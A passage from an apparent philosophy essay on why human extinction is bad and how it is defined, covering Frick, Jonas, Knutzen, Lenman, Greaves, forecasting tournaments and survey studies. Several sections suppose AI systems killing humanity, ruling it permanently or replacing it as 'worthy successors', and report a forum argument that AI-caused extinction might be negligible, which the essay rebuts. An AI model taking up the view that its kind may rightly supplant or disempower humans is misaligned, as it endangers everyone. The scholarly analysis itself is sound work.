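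Frick's account doesn't rely on population axiology or an estimate of the best possible future. Because humanity's final value doesn't grow with the number of future people, trillions of possible lives can't outweigh present deaths. Humanity's survival might still outweigh those deaths, but Frick deliberately takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are. Someone can accept all four of his steps and still think humanity's final value is worth far less than the 7.84 billion deaths it would have to outweigh to support Parfit's ranking.

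### Jonas on moral responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought we have an unconditional duty to keep humanity in existence. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argues that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do. If humans disappear, no one will be able to act rightly or wrongly. Jonas concludes that our first duty is to make sure that beings who can have duties continue to exist. He doesn't rely on the rights of future people, since he thinks people who don't exist have none.

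Jonas also thought that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. A patient may risk her own life on an operation, but a government or a company may not risk everyone's. He would therefore have rejected Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies, no matter how many years people alive today stood to gain.

It is hard to see why a universe without people would need morality. A beach needs lifeguards if people swim there, but nobody would open a beach to give lifeguards something to do. Knutzen (2023) similarly argues in *Unfinished Business* that justice gives us a reason to make institutions fair if humanity continues, but no reason to continue. Jonas could answer that animals would still suffer after we had gone and that only moral agents could choose to help them. That is a reason to stay, but it rests on the animals' welfare rather than the value of responsibility itself.

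For Jonas, extinction means the loss of moral responsibility, so he doesn't need to measure anyone's happiness or describe an ideal future. But his unconditional duty to preserve humanity is open to the objection about trading away present lives. Someone who put this duty above all others would have to accept billions of deaths to avoid even the smallest rise in the risk of extinction.

### Knutzen on unfinished projects

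In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. He didn't think we had any reason to create people just because they would be happy, and he treated his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Knutzen tries to turn this preference into a reason others could share.

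Knutzen distinguishes projects that have a goal from projects that don't. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so each generation can bring it closer to completion. Art, in Knutzen's view, has no such goal. People can go on making it, but it would be odd to ask how much was left to do. Finishing a project is valuable only if its goal is worth reaching, and Knutzen thinks understanding nature is clearly worthwhile. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would stop humanity from finishing such projects or making further progress on them.

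Knutzen compares this to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners won't see the finish, but if the team wins, they win too. Our generation can therefore care about discoveries that people will make long after we die.

Those discoveries could be valuable without making anyone happier. If physicists in the year 2500 found a single theory of all physical forces and nobody's life was any better for it, Knutzen thinks the discovery would still make humanity's future more meaningful. Knutzen distinguishes science from a project that a sceptic might compare it to, in which people across a continent hold lamps to form a vast pattern of lights that nobody will ever see from above. Knutzen agrees that the lights would be pointless, but argues that people take part in science for the sake of something they have good reason to want.

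Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that if a meaningful future is like a meaningful life, it gives us quite different reasons to prevent extinction from those Knutzen describes. On Susan Wolf's influential account, a person's life is meaningful only if they care about a worthwhile project and actively engage in it. Most people take no part in theoretical physics and many don't care how it turns out, so it isn't obvious that a breakthrough would give meaning to humanity as a whole. Knutzen suggests that it might if enough people cared.

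The value of finishing a project has a limit, unlike the total of happy lives. Once science was complete, whether that took another thousand years or another million, this argument would give us no further reason to avoid extinction. Suppose an AI helped scientists finish every worthwhile project and then sterilised everyone. We could still object that it had wronged the people it sterilised, but we could not object that it had left humanity's work unfinished. Knutzen accepts this limit because he thinks extinction could be bad for several reasons.

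This account also avoids population axiology, and it gives the value-loss measure a natural benchmark in the completion of the project. But somebody has to choose the projects and guess how far humanity could get with them. An anonymous reviewer asked Knutzen whose business was unfinished, since for much of history only privileged groups could take part in science. Knutzen replies that a project's loss can matter even if not everyone shares the project. That may be true, but then people with different projects will disagree about how much value extinction would destroy.

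### Kaczmarek and Beard on debts to the past

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

Suppose a mother works nights for ten years to put her son through medical school, then dies, and he drops out on a whim. She is no worse off, since she will never know, but many people would say he has wronged her by wasting what she gave him. Kaczmarek and Beard (2022) argue more generally in *Do We Owe the Past a Future* that if someone goes beyond her duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably believing that it will let others achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote that good. Many people in the past made such sacrifices for future generations. If we cause our own extinction, we prevent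 most of the good they hoped to make possible.

Finneron-Burns doubts that we can have a duty to make other people's sacrifices more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that someone who makes a sacrifice for us also entrusts us with getting as much good from it as we can. This is plausible for the medical student, who knew what his mother was doing and accepted it, but less plausible when nobody could refuse the sacrifice. For example, if a stranger in 1800 ruined himself for posterity, it isn't clear that a woman today has a duty to him to have a child.

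A second criticism bears more directly on population axiology. Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, argues that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. A soldier who died in 1944 so that Europeans could live in freedom has already made several generations freer, and extinction now can't undo that. Extinction reduces the good his sacrifice does only if it matters that later generations won't exist to enjoy the same freedom. So an account that seems to be about the past may depend on the value of possible future lives, which is the question that people who favour the extinction framing want to avoid.

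### Lenman on whether the date matters

Humanity can't last forever, because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy even if our descendants settle other galaxies. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman asked why it should matter whether extinction comes sooner or later.

Lenman considers the question from an impersonal and timeless point of view, as if looking at the whole of history at once. From this point of view, a longer human history mainly means more humans. Many people don't think it would be better if twice as many humans were alive today, so he asks why it should be better to have more of them spread over time. He also rejects the idea that extinction might interrupt the story of humanity, because he thinks human history has no natural narrative shape.

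Lenman thinks people have reasons to care about an extinction that would happen soon, but those reasons belong to the generations involved. Parents want their children to grow up and have children, and people don't want to grow old in an emptying world. Handfield similarly argues that our descendants' strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks any impartial reasons will probably favour ending the species eventually, so those generations may face a tragic conflict between impartial reasons and their own attachments and projects.

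If these are the only reasons to preserve humanity, delaying extinction just passes the loss to a later generation, which will have the same attachments and suffer the same disappointment. Preventing an AI from killing us is still urgent for us. But an impartial observer might not think it much better for humanity to end in the year 1,002,100 than in 2100, if both endings were equally painful.

Frick and Knutzen can resist part of Lenman's argument. Frick explains how we can want something to last without wanting more of it, as most of us do with a painting. On Knutzen's view, history doesn't need a natural shape, because humans gave it one by taking on projects that could succeed or fail. Lenman's argument is still a problem for anyone who doesn't count future people's welfare and has no other reason to preserve humanity.

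Lenman's account makes the fewest assumptions of these. Preventing extinction for the sake of people now alive doesn't require a population axiology, an ideal future or a forecast for the next million years. But on this account it isn't clear that extinction is bad in any special way, which brings Lenman close to the equivalence view.

### Three test cases

The table shows what happens in three cases to the things that supporters of each account want to preserve. In the first case, everyone freely decides to have no children. In the second, 10,000 people survive an AI disaster, and their descendants farm in reasonable comfort for a million years, never growing in number or learning anything new. In the third, an AI rules eight billion people forever, and their lives are barely worth living.

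| What ought to continue | Everyone chooses childlessness | 10,000 farmers survive | An AI rules forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditions and other things people value (Scheffler) | Lost | Partly kept | Depends on what the AI allows |
| Humanity, for its own sake (Frick) | Lost | Kept, if the farmers flourish | Kept in name, but without flourishing |
| Moral responsibility (Jonas) | Lost | Kept | Lost, if people no longer decide anything important |
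| Progress on shared projects (Knutzen) | Lost | Lost | Lost, if the AI stops research |
| The good that past sacrifices made possible (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

Lenman would see little to regret in universal childlessness if people had really stopped wanting successors. The others would all regret it, but they needn't think that anyone has a duty to become a parent. A reason to keep humanity going could instead be a reason to make childcare cheaper. Jonas goes furthest, because he denied that humanity has any right to commit suicide, though he thought an individual's right to do so was at least arguable. Scheffler's position is weaker than the table suggests, because if everyone chose to let humanity end, perhaps few would still care enough about their traditions to want them carried on.

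The farmers are a harder case. Finneron-Burns imagines a more extreme one, in which a man and a woman survive a catastrophe and can have children but can never rebuild the population. She suspects that most of us would wonder what the point was, and she argues that humanity is over even though humans are still alive. Yet 10,000 farmers could have friends, songs and grandchildren. Knutzen grants that people could live lives full of meaning after culture had stopped developing, but thinks that such a future would lack the larger meaning that comes from progress. Someone who cared only about unfinished projects would therefore say that the catastrophe happened when the AI struck, and that nothing more was lost when the last farmer died a million years later.

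Frick and Scheffler both want humanity to do more than survive. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". Neither philosopher could be satisfied with a regime that left eight billion people alive but miserable. Jonas likewise thought we must preserve a genuinely human life, which requires more than keeping people alive.

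These accounts differ from total utilitarianism in how they would judge a kinder AI that gives everyone a long and happy life, but forbids research and makes every important decision itself. On the total view, this could be one of the best possible futures. Jonas would say that people had lost their responsibility, and Knutzen that they had abandoned their unfinished work. Both could think that most of what mattered had been lost, even though everyone was alive and happy.

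Adding up people's welfare can also rank a bad future above a good one, as the philosopher Owen Clifton points out in the abstract of a paper on the value of rational activity, published by Queen's University. A dystopia of 100 trillion people with 1 unit of welfare each has twice the total welfare of a utopia of one trillion people with 50 units each. Clifton objects that utilitarians therefore can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not.

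Nearly all of these philosophers would therefore count extinction as a catastrophe, because it destroys everything they want to preserve. But they don't have a good reason to treat it as the threshold for catastrophe. Only someone who valued the bare survival of the species, however its members lived, would have such a reason.

### How bad survival would have to be

Requiring people to flourish brings welfare back into the argument, and Fanciullo thinks this undermines accounts that give humanity a value of its own. He compares a gentle extinction with a future in which everyone's life is miserable. Almost anyone would prefer extinction. But if all future lives were barely worth living, he expects most people would prefer survival, so he considers the futures in between.

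Suppose a trillion people are still to come, and each will have a welfare of either 1 or minus 1. If half the lives are good and half are bad, the total is zero. Someone who counts only welfare is then indifferent between survival and extinction, while someone who also values humanity for its own sake should prefer survival. If one of the good lives were bad instead, the total would be minus 2. If that is enough to make extinction better, humanity's own value is less than two units of welfare, which seems negligible.

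If extinction still isn't better, we can keep turning good lives into bad ones. Somebody who thinks humanity's own value is worth 100 billion units would start to prefer extinction when more than 550 billion lives were bad and fewer than 450 billion were good. Fanciullo argues that nobody could justify that figure over any other. He also doesn't think it helps to say that survival and extinction can't be precisely compared, just as we can't say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Survival would eventually become clearly worse, and the point where that happened would be just as arbitrary.

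The challenge is fair, but it applies whenever we care about more than one thing. A government that protects both privacy and public safety can't say exactly how many crimes it would have to prevent to justify reading everyone's letters, but we don't usually conclude that privacy has no value. Counting only welfare also leaves some arbitrary choices. As the earlier comparison of axiologies showed, someone has to decide which lives make the world better and how much suffering counts against happiness.

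On neutrality, Fanciullo shows that a person who values humanity for its own sake can avoid adding up trillions of lives, but must still judge how good those lives would be if she cares whether people flourish.

### Valuing the future without adding it up

A trillion people could live all at once and then die out, or they could live eight billion at a time for about 10,000 years, if each generation lasts 80 years. If their lives are equally good either way, the total view ranks the two histories equally. Frick can prefer the longer one because humanity survives for longer, and Knutzen can prefer it because later generations can build on what earlier ones learned. Both reasons concern the value of the future, but not how much welfare it contains.

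Someone can therefore reject the total view without accepting the equivalence view. They also don't have to accept the extinction framing, because a measure of value loss can include things other than welfare. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could be an existential catastrophe.

For example, suppose an analyst cares only about scientific understanding. She thinks humanity has 20% of what there is to know and will reach 80% if all goes well, while an AI dictatorship would let people reach only 35%. Extinction now would leave humanity's knowledge at 20%. Using the earlier formula, she calculates the fraction that the dictatorship destroys:

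(80 − 35) ÷ (80 − 20) = 75%

She has used no population axiology, and her answer would be the same whether the future held a billion people or a quadrillion. Her percentages for science are guesses, and she had to decide that science was what mattered.

These accounts also give the future less importance than the total view does. Cremer and Kemp observe that reasons such as obligations between generations can explain why people should worry about human extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. Someone who wants humanity to finish its work, or just to carry on, can care deeply about that without thinking it outweighs everything that happens to people now.

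But the analyst still has to say what ought to continue. If the AI dictatorship banned research but left every festival, language and religion alone, an analyst who cares about science would report a loss of 75% or more, while someone who cares about those traditions might report almost none.

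## Who counts as human, and when an extinction is premature

If an AI killed everyone and then completed physics, the project Knutzen cares about would be finished. Whether that future counts as human extinction depends on what "human" means. Many philosophers who write about existential risk don't use "human" or "humanity" for the biological species, because the end of *Homo sapiens* isn't always a catastrophe. If "extinction" is to mean a catastrophe, its definition has to exclude the harmless cases, and someone has to decide which cases those are.

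### From the end of a species to the loss of something valuable

Greaves starts from the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and revises it step by step.

Greaves's first change is to require that the extinction be "premature". Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and if it lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions.

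An extinction can be premature only relative to some other date, such as the date when people expect humanity to end. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, forecast threats to humanity. Bridget Williams reports that the median prediction for the year of human extinction was 15,000 among the superforecasters and 6261 among the experts. College graduates in a parallel survey had a median of 2500. An extinction in the year 3000 would be 12,000 years early by the superforecasters' median and 500 years late by the graduates'. This benchmark also absurdly implies that if everyone came to expect an AI to kill them in 2040, dying that year would not be premature.

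Comparing the date of an extinction with the latest date that physics allows avoids this problem, but it makes almost any extinction premature, including one a trillion years from now. Greaves needs a date before which it would be bad for humanity to end, and people choose that date by their values. A pro-extinctionist such as Benatar could hardly call a peaceful end too early. Someone who cares only about finishing science would pick the year it was finished.

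Greaves next replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life" to account for successors. If our descendants evolved until biologists classed them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but she thinks that alone would be no cause for concern. She takes the same view of replacement by genetically enhanced "posthumans" or by AI, provided that they have what makes humans special. By this she means a high degree of sentience, which gives humans a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and the intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets.

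This change assumes that humans matter because of what they can feel and do. Frick values humanity for similar capacities, but he wants humanity itself to last. On his reasoning, replacing it with an equally gifted species looks like demolishing an old cathedral to build another just as beautiful. The new wording also needs a threshold for these capacities. Chimpanzees are sentient and fairly intelligent, yet Greaves clearly doesn't mean that human extinction would be harmless as long as chimpanzees survived.

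The last change deals with place. Greaves doesn't require the survivors to live on Earth, because people living well on Mars would be no less valuable. But the end of everyone from Earth should still count as a catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation exists, because its existence does nothing to reduce the loss. Her final wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

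This wording still leaves some cases unclear. Bostrom has pointed out that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth if humans died out. Suppose an AI destroys us and itself in 2100, and intelligent descendants of raccoons appear thirty million years later. Intelligent life from Earth has ended and then begun again, and the definition doesn't settle whether that was an extinction. Anyone trying to decide would probably ask how far the new species' lives made up for the human lives that never happened.

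Greaves explains in a footnote that the aim of her revisions is a long future with large numbers of beings who have high welfare. An AI without feelings could bring that about by replacing humanity and then creating huge numbers of happy creatures, and she allows that this need not be an existential catastrophe. A definition built to serve this aim is no longer neutral between people who share it and people who don't. Somebody who wants humans in particular to continue has no reason to accept the change from "human" to "intelligent and sentient".

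### Broad and narrow senses of "humanity"

Three other definitions are about as broad as Greaves's but use different tests. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, since he focuses on humans as the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Greaves and MacAskill, in their case for strong longtermism, include descendants of *Homo sapiens* with at least comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological.

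All of these writers would count a wise, kind and conscious machine as part of humanity, provided that we had created it, but they would disagree about machines that lacked some of these traits. An AI that outwits everyone but feels nothing fits the wording of Bostrom's definition of humanity. It fits Ord's if it can act on moral reasons, while Greaves and MacAskill would have to decide whether a being without feelings has moral status. An AI that enjoyed its existence intensely but had no grasp of right and wrong might meet Greaves and MacAskill's definition and fail Ord's. Bostrom couldn't call a takeover by the unfeeling AI the extinction of humanity, but he could still call it an existential catastrophe, because his definition of that term also covers the loss of desirable development.

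Sienicki and Sienicki use "human" in the narrow sense of *Homo sapiens*, as most newspaper readers presumably would.

Torres argues that these different senses can make agreement about extinction superficial. Two people may both say that we must avoid human extinction, when one means that *Homo sapiens* must survive and the other accepts a broad definition and is working to create a posthuman species that will supplant *Homo sapiens*. The first person would find that goal repugnant. Torres suggests that some transhumanist and longtermist views might be classified as pro-extinctionist. Torres also says that if a superintelligent AI of the right kind killed everybody and took our place, people who use the broad definition would have to describe it as something more like genocide than the killing of all humanity.

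This weakens the argument that people can work together against extinction without agreeing on why it is bad. That argument allows for different reasons but assumes a common goal. Here the goals differ too, because some people want to prevent human extinction while others want only to delay it until better successors exist.

They can still cooperate against some dangers, such as an AI that would kill everyone and has no feelings or morals of its own. Most campaigners seem to have this kind of AI in mind. But they would disagree about a laboratory that set out to build our replacements. A government couldn't work out which of them to side with from a statement that only mentions "extinction".

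### The case for and against worthy successors

The case for welcoming successors relies on impartiality. Greaves argues that the loss of humanity would matter more than the loss of another species because humans have a greater capacity for well-being and are more intelligent. An AI might exceed us in both respects. If so, the same reasoning suggests that its survival would matter more than ours, and preferring humans just because they are human would look like favouritism.

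A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum takes this further and suggests that human extinction caused by advanced AI might pose a negligible existential risk. He argues that humans have driven many species to extinction without much harming the world's prospects, and that a more capable species could do more to improve the world. He also expects the AI to be more altruistic than humans and to avoid mass suffering, for example by persuading people to have fewer children while a booming economy supported them.

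The argument depends on that expectation of altruism, which intelligence alone doesn't justify. Humans are the most intelligent of the great apes, yet all the other great apes are endangered. An AI might likewise have a great capacity to improve the world but use that capacity for something else.

Worthy successors would not make the killing acceptable either. An equivalence theorist would condemn the murder of eight billion people no matter how happy the machines were afterwards. A total utilitarian could hold that trillions of happy machines outweigh those deaths, which many people would regard as a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

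Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI feels anything. An AI trained on human writing might describe feelings beautifully whether or not it has them. A mistake about this would be hard to undo after humans were gone. Suppose a human future is worth 100, and a future of AI successors is worth 120 if they are sentient and nothing if they aren't. Even someone indifferent to the human deaths should prefer the successors only if the chance that they are sentient is above 83%.

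People can also object that AI successors would not be ours. Scheffler's reader who loves a musical tradition wants others to carry it on, and an AI might store every recording without wanting to sing. But some reasons for preserving humanity would also count in favour of a suitable AI successor. It could continue Knutzen's scientific project, and if it could take responsibility for its actions, the universe would still contain the capacity that Jonas thought we had a duty to preserve.

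Another definition on the forum openly includes the value judgement. Under it, extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no "morally valuable successor" replaces it, and guaranteed extinction has a value of zero. A commenter objected that a violent extinction would be worse than zero, while a pleasant one that took a million years would be better. A co-author agreed that they should at least have said "near-term extinction", so they also needed a condition about timing, much as Greaves did.

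Putting moral value into the definition stops people from comparing their forecasts. Suppose two analysts agree that there is a 10% chance of conscious AIs replacing every human, and that nothing else could wipe us out. One thinks the AIs' lives would be as valuable as ours and reports an extinction risk of zero. The other thinks they would have no moral worth and reports 10%. The analysts seem to disagree about AI when they disagree only about ethics.

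### Counting members of *Homo sapiens*

Defenders of neutrality can avoid these problems by defining extinction as the death of every member of the biological species. Whether our successors are good is then a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this definition strictly. A catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived, and neither would the loss of a population's ability to reproduce. Humanity would not yet be extinct if the only survivor were a ninety-year-old woman alone on an island.

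Forecasters have had to define human extinction explicitly so that their predictions can be judged. The prediction-market question *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* uses a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Under that definition, humans are biological creatures who descend from people of about the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or who could have viable offspring with those people. AIs and "ems" (computer emulations of human brains) don't count. The answer is "no" if even one human is known to survive anywhere in the observable universe.

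For its questions about humanity's future, the tournament used a similar definition based on people alive in 2022. According to Williams, it also counted a creature as human if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify it as *Homo*. The genealogical test addresses Greaves's worry about evolution, since our distant descendants remain human however strange they look, as long as mothers keep giving birth to them. The tournament added the panel because the boundary of a species is not sharp. But the professors would judge biology rather than moral worth, so people with very different values could accept their verdict.

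The tournament's questions about extinction risk counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so they "didn't require literal extinction", as *The Extinction Tournament* notes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same threshold in *Conditional Trees* when they asked experts about extinction from AI. The population had to fall below it at some time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

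A threshold above zero makes sense if the point is to capture disasters from which humanity can't recover. But on the lowest estimate Torres cites for a self-sustaining population, 150 people, the forecasters would count 4,900 survivors as extinct even though they might repopulate the Earth. On the highest, 40,000, a group of 20,000 is probably doomed, but the forecasters wouldn't count it as extinct until much later. The deadline of 2100 is also a convention. It stands in for "premature", so nobody has to say how long humanity ought to last, but it excludes a catastrophe in which AI reduces us to 5,000 people in 2101.

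These conventions are harmless as long as everyone knows them, and they let people with different values compare numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in a forecasting tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

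We still can't tell from the numbers how worried anyone is. Williams lists the emergence of post-human beings among the things participants disagreed about when estimating how long humanity would last. Imagine a forecaster who gives a 30% chance that everyone will happily move into computers by 2300, which she looks forward to, and a separate 5% chance that AI will kill everyone by then. Both outcomes count as extinction on the biological definition, so she reports a 35% risk. A colleague who thinks nobody will ever live in a computer reports the same figure, but he is terrified, because his 35% is entirely the chance that AI will kill everyone.

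A question can separate these two forecasters only if it distinguishes good replacements from bad ones. Another prediction-market question, *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct…*, counts non-biological successors as part of humanity if biological humans "voluntarily turned into" them. By this definition, the people in the computers are still human. But it is hard to judge whether they moved voluntarily after a superintelligent AI spent years recommending it.

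### Questions that join extinction to other outcomes

Some studies cover outcomes other than extinction because those outcomes seem about as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a member of the research team explains that the team first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Ord's, but couldn't find satisfactory tests for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

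An existential catastrophe here means extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts if it begins before 2100 and, for the next million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays below one million. On this definition, the experts concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

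The 10,000 farmers from the earlier example would count as a collapse because their numbers never grow. The permanent AI dictatorship, with eight billion people alive under it, would count only if their economy also shrank to almost nothing. The team got its clear wording by leaving out this kind of dictatorship, the outcome on which the extinction framing and a value-loss measure differ most.

In a discussion with Jhrosenberg about how to define an AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to handle successors. A takeover would count if humans hadn't intended the AIs in control to succeed them, or if they had but the AIs were "importantly misaligned". The AIs would meet that description if the group that appointed them would later think it much better to have aligned them properly or kept control. Greenblatt regretted the definition's complexity. It also depends only on the judgment of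 whoever appointed the AIs, so if a few enthusiasts handed over the world and remained delighted with the result, everyone else's objections would not make it a bad takeover.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the best-known survey figures on AI and extinction. In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions:

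| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction, because each respondent had to decide which kinds of disempowerment were "similarly" severe. Researchers might disagree about whether to include a future in which AIs keep humans as contented pets. It's also unclear whether they should have counted a dictatorship run by a few people who control an AI, since some humans would still be in charge.

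The answers are also too rough to show fine distinctions. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the chance of it happening that way can't exceed the overall chance, yet the median estimate was twice as high. When Grace and colleagues asked separately about the chance that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median was again 5%. Many respondents may have had a general idea of the worst AI could do and given roughly the same number for it each time.

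### Four ways for *Homo sapiens* to end

These four cases all end with no living member of *Homo sapiens*. In the first, everyone freely has their mind copied into a computer and lets their body die. In the second, sentient AIs kill everyone and then live happily. In the third, the AIs that kill everyone feel nothing and never create anything that does. In the fourth, people choose to have small families until, after many centuries, nobody is left.

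| Case | No *Homo sapiens* left | No intelligent life from Earth (Bostrom) | No intelligent, sentient life from Earth (Greaves) | What people may still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital descendants | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct, if the copies are conscious | Whether a copy of a person is that person |
| Sentient AI successors | Extinct | Not extinct | Not extinct | Whether happy successors can make up for the killing |
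| Non-sentient AI | Extinct | Not extinct | Extinct | How much is lost besides the victims' lives |
| Slow voluntary decline | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct, but premature only if humanity should have lasted longer | Whether a freely chosen end is a loss at all |

Filling in the *Homo sapiens* column requires no value judgement, but its entry is the same in all four cases, so it doesn't explain why anyone should fear one of them more than another.

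If the copies are conscious and everyone made an informed choice, the move into computers is hard to call a disaster unless one values the biological species itself. If the copies feel nothing, everybody has died by mistake. The strict definition counts both cases as human extinction.

Broad definitions of "human" handle the case of sentient successors worse. An analyst who used one could expect AI to murder eight billion people and still truthfully report no risk of extinction, because the successors would count as human. It would be better to call this a catastrophe because of the killing, and to argue separately about how much of the future's value would survive.

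Warnings about extinction best suit the case of the non-sentient AI. Equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and most pro-extinctionists would condemn that outcome. It counts as extinction under every definition in the table except Bostrom's, under which the AI is a survivor.

Extinction through slow population decline is less imminent than the news about falling birth rates might suggest. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) points out that even demographers who recognised how low world fertility might fall reported no results ending in extinction. Williams cites a model in which women have 1.2 children on average, about half the present world rate. Even then, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200, and 30 billion in all.

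Whether extinction after 30 billion more births would be premature depends on which forecast we compare it with. The college graduates' median forecast was 9 billion more births, so 30 billion would be more than three times what they expected. The superforecasters' median was 500 billion, so 470 billion of the people they expected would never exist. Whether that is a loss is again a question of population axiology.

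## What surveys and experiments show about judgements of extinction

Psychologists have asked several thousand non-philosophers about human extinction and the value of extra lives. The answers are relevant to the case for neutrality, which assumes that people with different values agree about extinction.

That agreement could be about any of three claims: that extinction is bad, that it is worse than near-extinction by more than the extra deaths, or that it is bad because of the lost future. An equivalence theorist thinks a violent extinction would be terrible but rejects the last two claims. So a survey in which most people call extinction bad doesn't show whether they agree with her or with Parfit.

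### How many people think extinction is bad

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% said bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also let people answer "good" or "neither". Extinction within the next hundred years would be bad according to 69% of one American sample (185 people), 66% of another (251 people) and 70% of a Chinese sample (143 people). Between 6% and 10% of each sample said it would be good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said neither.

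The results from China and the United States were similar, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes for an international agreement, although the samples were small and online. But two thirds is well short of "nearly everyone". This is surprising because Coleman and colleagues report that most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everybody and involved great suffering. Perhaps some of those who answered "neither" were thinking of the world afterwards, when nobody would be left to care.

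Support for preventing extinction also depends on how researchers ask about it. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

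They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above the participants' own median estimates of the risk, which were 5% and 15%. A 30% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, so people who require a probability that high don't seem to be multiplying deaths by probabilities. In a later experiment, a short course on how to do this made no significant difference to the probability people required.

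Broad agreement that extinction is bad helps a campaign find supporters, but most people would presumably say the same of many lesser disasters.

### Testing Parfit's comparison

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him about which difference is greater. They used three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

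Participants first ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

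They randomly divided 1,251 British participants among five versions of the task, and then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans:

- The control version gave only the three outcomes.
- The animals version was about the world's zebras instead of its people.
- In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
- The salience version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that left survivors and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.
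- In the utopia version, humanity either avoided the catastrophe or recovered from it, and then lived for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

The researchers also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited the second group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk.

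The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Animals | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
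| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

As Parfit predicted, most people did not share his view that the last deaths make the greater difference. In the control version, only about a fifth of the British and American participants agreed with him.

But the other four fifths may also believe in special badness. With a population of 8 billion, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion more. Suppose a participant thinks losing humanity's future is as bad as 3 billion deaths. For her, the step to extinction is as bad as 4.6 billion deaths, nearly three times as bad as the extra deaths alone. She would still answer that the first difference is greater, because 6.4 billion is more than 4.6 billion. The task detects this belief only in people who think the lost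 future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths.

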